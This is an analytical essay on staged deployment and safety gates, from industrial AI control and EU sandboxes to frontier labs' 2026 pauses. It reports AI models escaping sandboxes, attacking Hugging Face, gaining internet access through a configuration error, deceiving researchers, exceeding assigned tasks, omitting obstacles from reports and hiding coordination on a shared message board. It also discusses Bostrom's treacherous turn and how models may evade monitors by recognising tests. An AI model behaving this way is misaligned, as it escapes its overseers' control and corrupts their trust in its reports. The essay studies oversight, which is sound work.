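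DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes the next stage, in which the system took direct control. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one within limits the operators set. It discards an action when its confidence in that action is too low. The data centre's own control system then checks the action against the limits again before carrying it out.

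Operators can take back control at any time. If the connection fails or an action would break a limit, control passes automatically to the conventional rules that ran the plant before. This rollback is more dependable than most because the old controller stays on site, ready to run, and the building warms up slowly enough to give the controller time to take over.

Average savings rose from 12% when the system started to about 30% after nine months, as it collected more data. DeepMind had kept the limits narrow at first, giving up some savings for reliability. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports that a related system later saved about 9% and 13% in two commercial facilities. Results from Google's own well-instrumented sites therefore poorly predict savings in other buildings, which need their own trial.

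### The EU's regulatory sandboxes

The European Union's AI Act offers a general version of such stages for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Unlike the sandboxes described earlier, this kind can include tests on real people. The company stays liable for any damage, but it faces no administrative fines if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can stop the testing if there is no way to reduce a significant risk.

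The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. They need an approved plan and, with few exceptions, the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem at once, suspend the test until it has, or end the test. Where national law allows, a plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. This is a weakness, because a test can begin without anyone having examined the plan.

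The Act originally required every member state to have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year gave them more time. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, companies can use these tests to prepare for these duties.

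### Which gates used numbers

| Gate | Number set in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless testing stages | 50,000 miles each | whether the remaining risk is unreasonable |
| Waymo's return to California's freeways | none announced | whether the corrective action is effective |
| Wider use of AI in breast screening | at most 20% more cancers between screenings | whether 20% is acceptable, and whether the result applies elsewhere |
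| Updates under an FDA plan | pass marks for each type of change | which changes and tests the plan includes |
| Direct control of cooling | operating limits and a minimum confidence | when to widen the limits |
| EU tests in real conditions | six months, with one extension | whether the plan is safe enough |

Only the screening trial, the FDA plans and the cooling system had numbers that measured performance closely enough to decide whether a system should move to the next stage. California's mileage and the EU's time limit measure how much testing a company has done, and a company can satisfy both with an unsafe system. The decisions to stop Cruise and Waymo rested on judgement, which is reasonable for a rule for halting deployment.

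Relying on judgement is harder to defend when deciding whether cars can return, because the company has an interest in the decision and the public can't check it. The DMV could instead announce a numerical threshold for their return. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the freeway closures they encounter, Waymo would need to encounter about 3,000 in a row without entering one. It could record many of these encounters with safety drivers at the wheel.

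## How do frontier AI companies stage their models, and does it make them safer?

A company needs approval from two agencies to sell driverless taxi rides in California. The companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly set their own gates and decide for themselves whether a model has passed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed several models at such gates, which gives some evidence of what the gates can catch.

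### From checkpoint to customer

Training a frontier model takes months, during which engineers save and test *checkpoints*, copies of the unfinished model. Employees then use the model in their own work, outside specialists test it, selected customers may get it early, and eventually anyone can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

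During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their sandboxes. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit would still allow up to 12 escapes if 1,200 agents, the number involved in the July 2026 incident, each tried once. OpenAI doesn't claim that its sandboxes are unbreakable, and it monitors everything its frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, software pauses the work and alerts security staff.

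A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output of frontier research models if it becomes unavailable, so an agent running on one could not avoid a halt by disabling it. How soon someone gives the order matters more than the 35 seconds. If 1,200 agents each took an action every five seconds, they would take 8,400 actions in 35 seconds but more than 100 million in six days, which is about how long the agents in July were active.

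Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use the model, which has access to the internet and company systems. Few people have it at this stage, but it may have more authority than a typical customer would ever give it. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

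Some models are released only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This kind of launch limits access according to how people will use the model. It is less useful as a test for general release, because security engineers at large companies don't behave like the public, and few of them will try to trick the model into helping with a crime.

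### Who decides, and on what grounds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical level, the company requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

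The thresholds describe abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first time it had used that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People could disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-protected". By November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reports, and rated Astra High for its ability to improve AI. OpenAI can therefore still release a model rated Critical if it adds safeguards and judges them sufficient.

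*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising its safety framework in August and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

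Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or similar weapons. This gate is cautious because the developer must add the safeguards if it is uncertain, without waiting for proof of danger. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

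The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a *critical capability level*. A corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate. This version also extended the review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Companies are therefore adding checks on internal use, though they introduced them at different times and for different reasons. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which it described as its first such review, before it let employees use an early version of Mythos Preview widely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for an even earlier check, in which a developer produces structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI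 treats full safety cases as a future goal because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### The brakes of 2026

The two companies reported at least six stops or delays in the second half of the year:

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | a model had reached outside systems during tests | stronger safeguards |
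| September 20 to October 1 | training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access | closing the security gap |
| September 28 | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | its behaviour in safety tests | meeting OpenAI's standards |
| autumn | general release of Anthropic's new frontier models | filters against misuse were not good enough | better filters |
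| by November | full internal deployment of one Anthropic model | testing and monitoring needed more work | further tests and stronger controls |
| November to January | training of Anthropic's next model | security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with both |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the August stop came after the attack on Hugging Face. The September pause is better evidence that monitoring had improved. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company before anyone stopped them. In September, monitors detected a research model that had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused work for 11 days while it investigated and closed the gap.

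### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the cancellation. OpenAI had expected the new model to work much better without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

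This gate worked. The company gave up a stronger product because of how the model behaved, before any customers were harmed. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update after letting good test results outweigh its testers' doubts.

Evaluation awareness makes this result more convincing, because it weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. In the earlier invented example, a pass gave the developer almost no evidence that the model was sound, because the unsound model usually recognised the test and passed it. A failure still multiplies the odds that the model is unsound by about four, since the unsound model fails 4% of the time and the sound one 1%. A developer can therefore have good reason to stop a model that fails a test, even if passing that test would be a poor reason to release it.

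GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so it may behave differently in use despite the similar scores. It evidently met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. But OpenAI described that standard only in words, and outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" how far the earlier model fell short or whether the standard stayed the same.

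### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development and listed steps his company had already taken. Some news reports conflated these steps, which affect three different stages.

Staging can start with *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the main purposes as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

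Anthropic has also restricted the use of finished models. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its *misuse classifiers*, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic on both steps.

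The last step concerns what a company may use a new model for internally. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. The wait begins after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and delays using that model for research that makes future models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance. He proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

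Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates of what these measures achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. According to the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect, if developers keep them up for as long as AI is speeding up its own development:

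| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in December, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. A waiting period stops researchers from using the newest model, and they lose that time again with every generation.

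Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because a company can release its next product six weeks late and still reach a distant milestone only a few days later. The delay was mainly meant to improve security, which that estimate doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be better protected from its first day, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. That benefit depends on what the security team finishes by January, which is harder to estimate than when those capabilities will arrive.

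### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models step by step is a safety measure. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that releasing weaker systems first keeps developers from having only "one shot to get it right" and gives people, companies and governments time to see what is coming and adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it once imagined highly capable AI arriving in a single jump, which made it sensible to treat even GPT-2 with great caution. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and thinks the best way to prepare for the next one is to learn from the current one.

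The argument for releasing models in stages is that developers cannot foresee every use and misuse in a laboratory, so some faults will appear only after release, but these faults do little harm while models are weak. Developers repair them, other people learn to protect themselves, and the lessons still apply to the next model because it differs only moderately from the last.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed iterative deployment among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar reasoning to law, advising governments to agree on some safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn from experience.

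OpenAI has learned from releasing its models. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days and then added sycophancy to its release tests. It also forecasts misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, which it would not have if it had never released a model. In both cases, though, engineers could see the failure, reverse it and fix it before a much more capable model arrived. The objections to iterative deployment are about failures that engineers could not see, could not reverse or could not fix in time.

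### Harm that appears late or not at all

A flattering chatbot annoys some users within a day, but other effects, such as students learning less or people becoming dependent on a chatbot for companionship, could take a year to show in statistics. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a company releases a new model every ten weeks and a harm takes six months to appear, the company will have released two more models by then, and researchers will struggle to tell which model caused the harm.

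Harm can also go unnoticed inside the company that builds the model. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. The company discovered this only after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Many people must have looked at those models' results during that time without learning how the models got them.

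The best reply is that keeping a model in the laboratory doesn't reveal slow harms either, because nobody can measure what a chatbot does to students who have never used it. Gradual release at least lets researchers compare people who got the model early with people who got it late, if the company keeps the two groups apart long enough and allows them to be studied. This is a good argument for slower stages than a release every ten weeks allows. The remedy for hidden behaviour such as the message board is better monitoring before release, which OpenAI says it has since introduced.

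### A model that behaves well until it has power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system could behave well in tests and still be dangerous. If the system has goals that its developers would not accept and is intelligent enough to understand its situation, its best plan while it is weak is to cooperate, because developers switch off systems that misbehave and give more freedom to those that behave well. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Each stage of a rollout would then produce a clean record, which would persuade developers to give the system the power it needs to pursue its own goals.

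The conservative calculation for driverless cars shows that the value of staging here depends on how often deceptive models give themselves away. Suppose a developer is initially 92% sure that a model has no such hidden goals. If a deceptive model would pass every stage as reliably as an honest one, the developer is still only 92% sure after any number of successful stages. If a deceptive model instead has a 20% chance of giving itself away at each of four stages, it gets through all four only 41% of the time, and the developer can be about 97% sure of a model that passes them all.

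In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth argues more broadly that if developers can see problems and fix them one after another, they will probably manage without special effort. He concludes that people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on cases where that cycle breaks down. This can happen because AI improves too fast for a second attempt, because a system deceives its developers, or because ordinary training on people's approval rewards a model for hiding problems as well as for avoiding them.

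How a developer responds to a failed test affects how many unsound models remain. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are unsound, and a test catches eight of them. If the developer discards those eight, two unsound models remain among 92, or about 2%. Suppose instead that the developer retrains the eight until they pass, which makes four of them sound and teaches the other four to hide the problem. Six of the 100 models are then unsound, and all six pass the test. An outsider who knows only that a company shelved one version and later released another can't tell whether the company discarded the failed model or retrained it until it passed.

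The best reply to Bostrom is that deception is a skill, and models will probably attempt it before they are good at it. Researchers caught GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive them. Developers also have evidence besides a model's good behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, and *adversarial auditing*, in which testers search for hidden misbehaviour. The company explains where each method falls short. Engineers can also enforce limits outside the model that work regardless of the model's goals.

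This reply is convincing for models that still make detectable mistakes, but less so as models get better at recognising tests and evading monitors, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have done. Staged deployment could give early warning of deception, but only if developers take the first clumsy attempts seriously, because later ones may be harder to see. A fall in the number of detected lies would not prove that models have become more honest.

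### Competition at the gate

A company that holds a model back at a gate immediately loses time to rivals that keep working. If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. OpenAI itself argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the website ai-today.org.

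The companies' rules already allow for competitive pressure. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that one company's pause would leave the field to less careful developers. That may be true, but rules that companies can relax in response to less careful competitors will be weakest when the whole industry is rushing.

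Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, candidates who join because of it are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), which gives his view some support. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the price might have behaved differently if a rival had launched a better model that week.

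Shared rules would remove much of the problem. OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. One suggested measure of progress combines perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with other tests. The proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

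Amodei wants the US government to be able to block both releases and internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over which risks are unacceptable, because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to avoid them. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Such a limit is much easier to check than a safety case, but it slows safe and unsafe research alike unless it exempts safety work.

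Lifland also thinks that a slowdown in America alone would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, which staging cannot settle in advance.

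### Damage before release

The case for iterative deployment assumes that a model can do little harm before its release, and the attack on Hugging Face contradicts that assumption. OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models also broke into parts of its own research systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. No customer was using them, so even a perfect safety check before public release would have made no difference.

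California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes, and wants a court to order safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement that eWeek quotes, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Employees' ordinary use is also risky because a model that writes a company's code and helps with its research can influence the next model before outsiders have seen the current one. If engineers later find that the model made subtle mistakes or deliberately left flaws, they can switch it off but would still have to find everything it wrote. A two-week wait before that work begins gives them time to test the model, but does not help with faults that take longer to find.

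A defender of staging can say that these incidents show gates in the wrong place, and that the companies have been moving them. OpenAI has added a review before employee use and monitors research models from the start. Anthropic has restricted a model's internal use, and Amodei proposes a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. This strengthens the case for staging but weakens one argument for iterative deployment, because a company can't count on learning from minor public mistakes if its models can already do serious harm in the laboratory. It has to learn about such models mostly from contained tests, which are limited in realism, and from small incidents that monitors catch early.

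The 2026 record is consistent with gates having made released models safer. OpenAI kept at least one badly behaved model from the public and caught an internet breach early. But no company has built equally capable models without gates for comparison, so nobody can say how much harm the gates prevented. Nobody can count the dangerous models that passed unnoticed, either.

### What outsiders can check

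The numbers in these policies, such as Control Room's 35 seconds, the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay, mostly measure time or effort, as California's mileage rule for driverless cars does. A company can therefore meet them with an unsafe model. The decisions about risk depend on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "the bar". Companies could attach numbers to some of these phrases. For example, OpenAI already forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in real conversations, so it could publish the highest rate of deception at which it would still release a model.

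Outsiders can read the published policies and system cards, and they can test a model once it is on sale. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union. Among other things, the framework covers *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries.

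The public depends on companies to disclose what happens before release. OpenAI's employees can flag a safety incident for possible publication, but disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These arrangements are the best check so far, but they are voluntary, and the companies choose their assessors. METR works with both companies, which helps it compare them but leaves the public dependent on a few groups.

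Anthropic's training delay is a good test of such access. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be *safety-washing*, a pretence of caution. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that a false announcement would be so damaging that somebody inside would probably expose it. Neither can check, because from outside a company's computers look equally busy whether they are pretraining models or refining them. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule of training runs could find out fairly quickly, and could tell the public if Anthropic allowed it.
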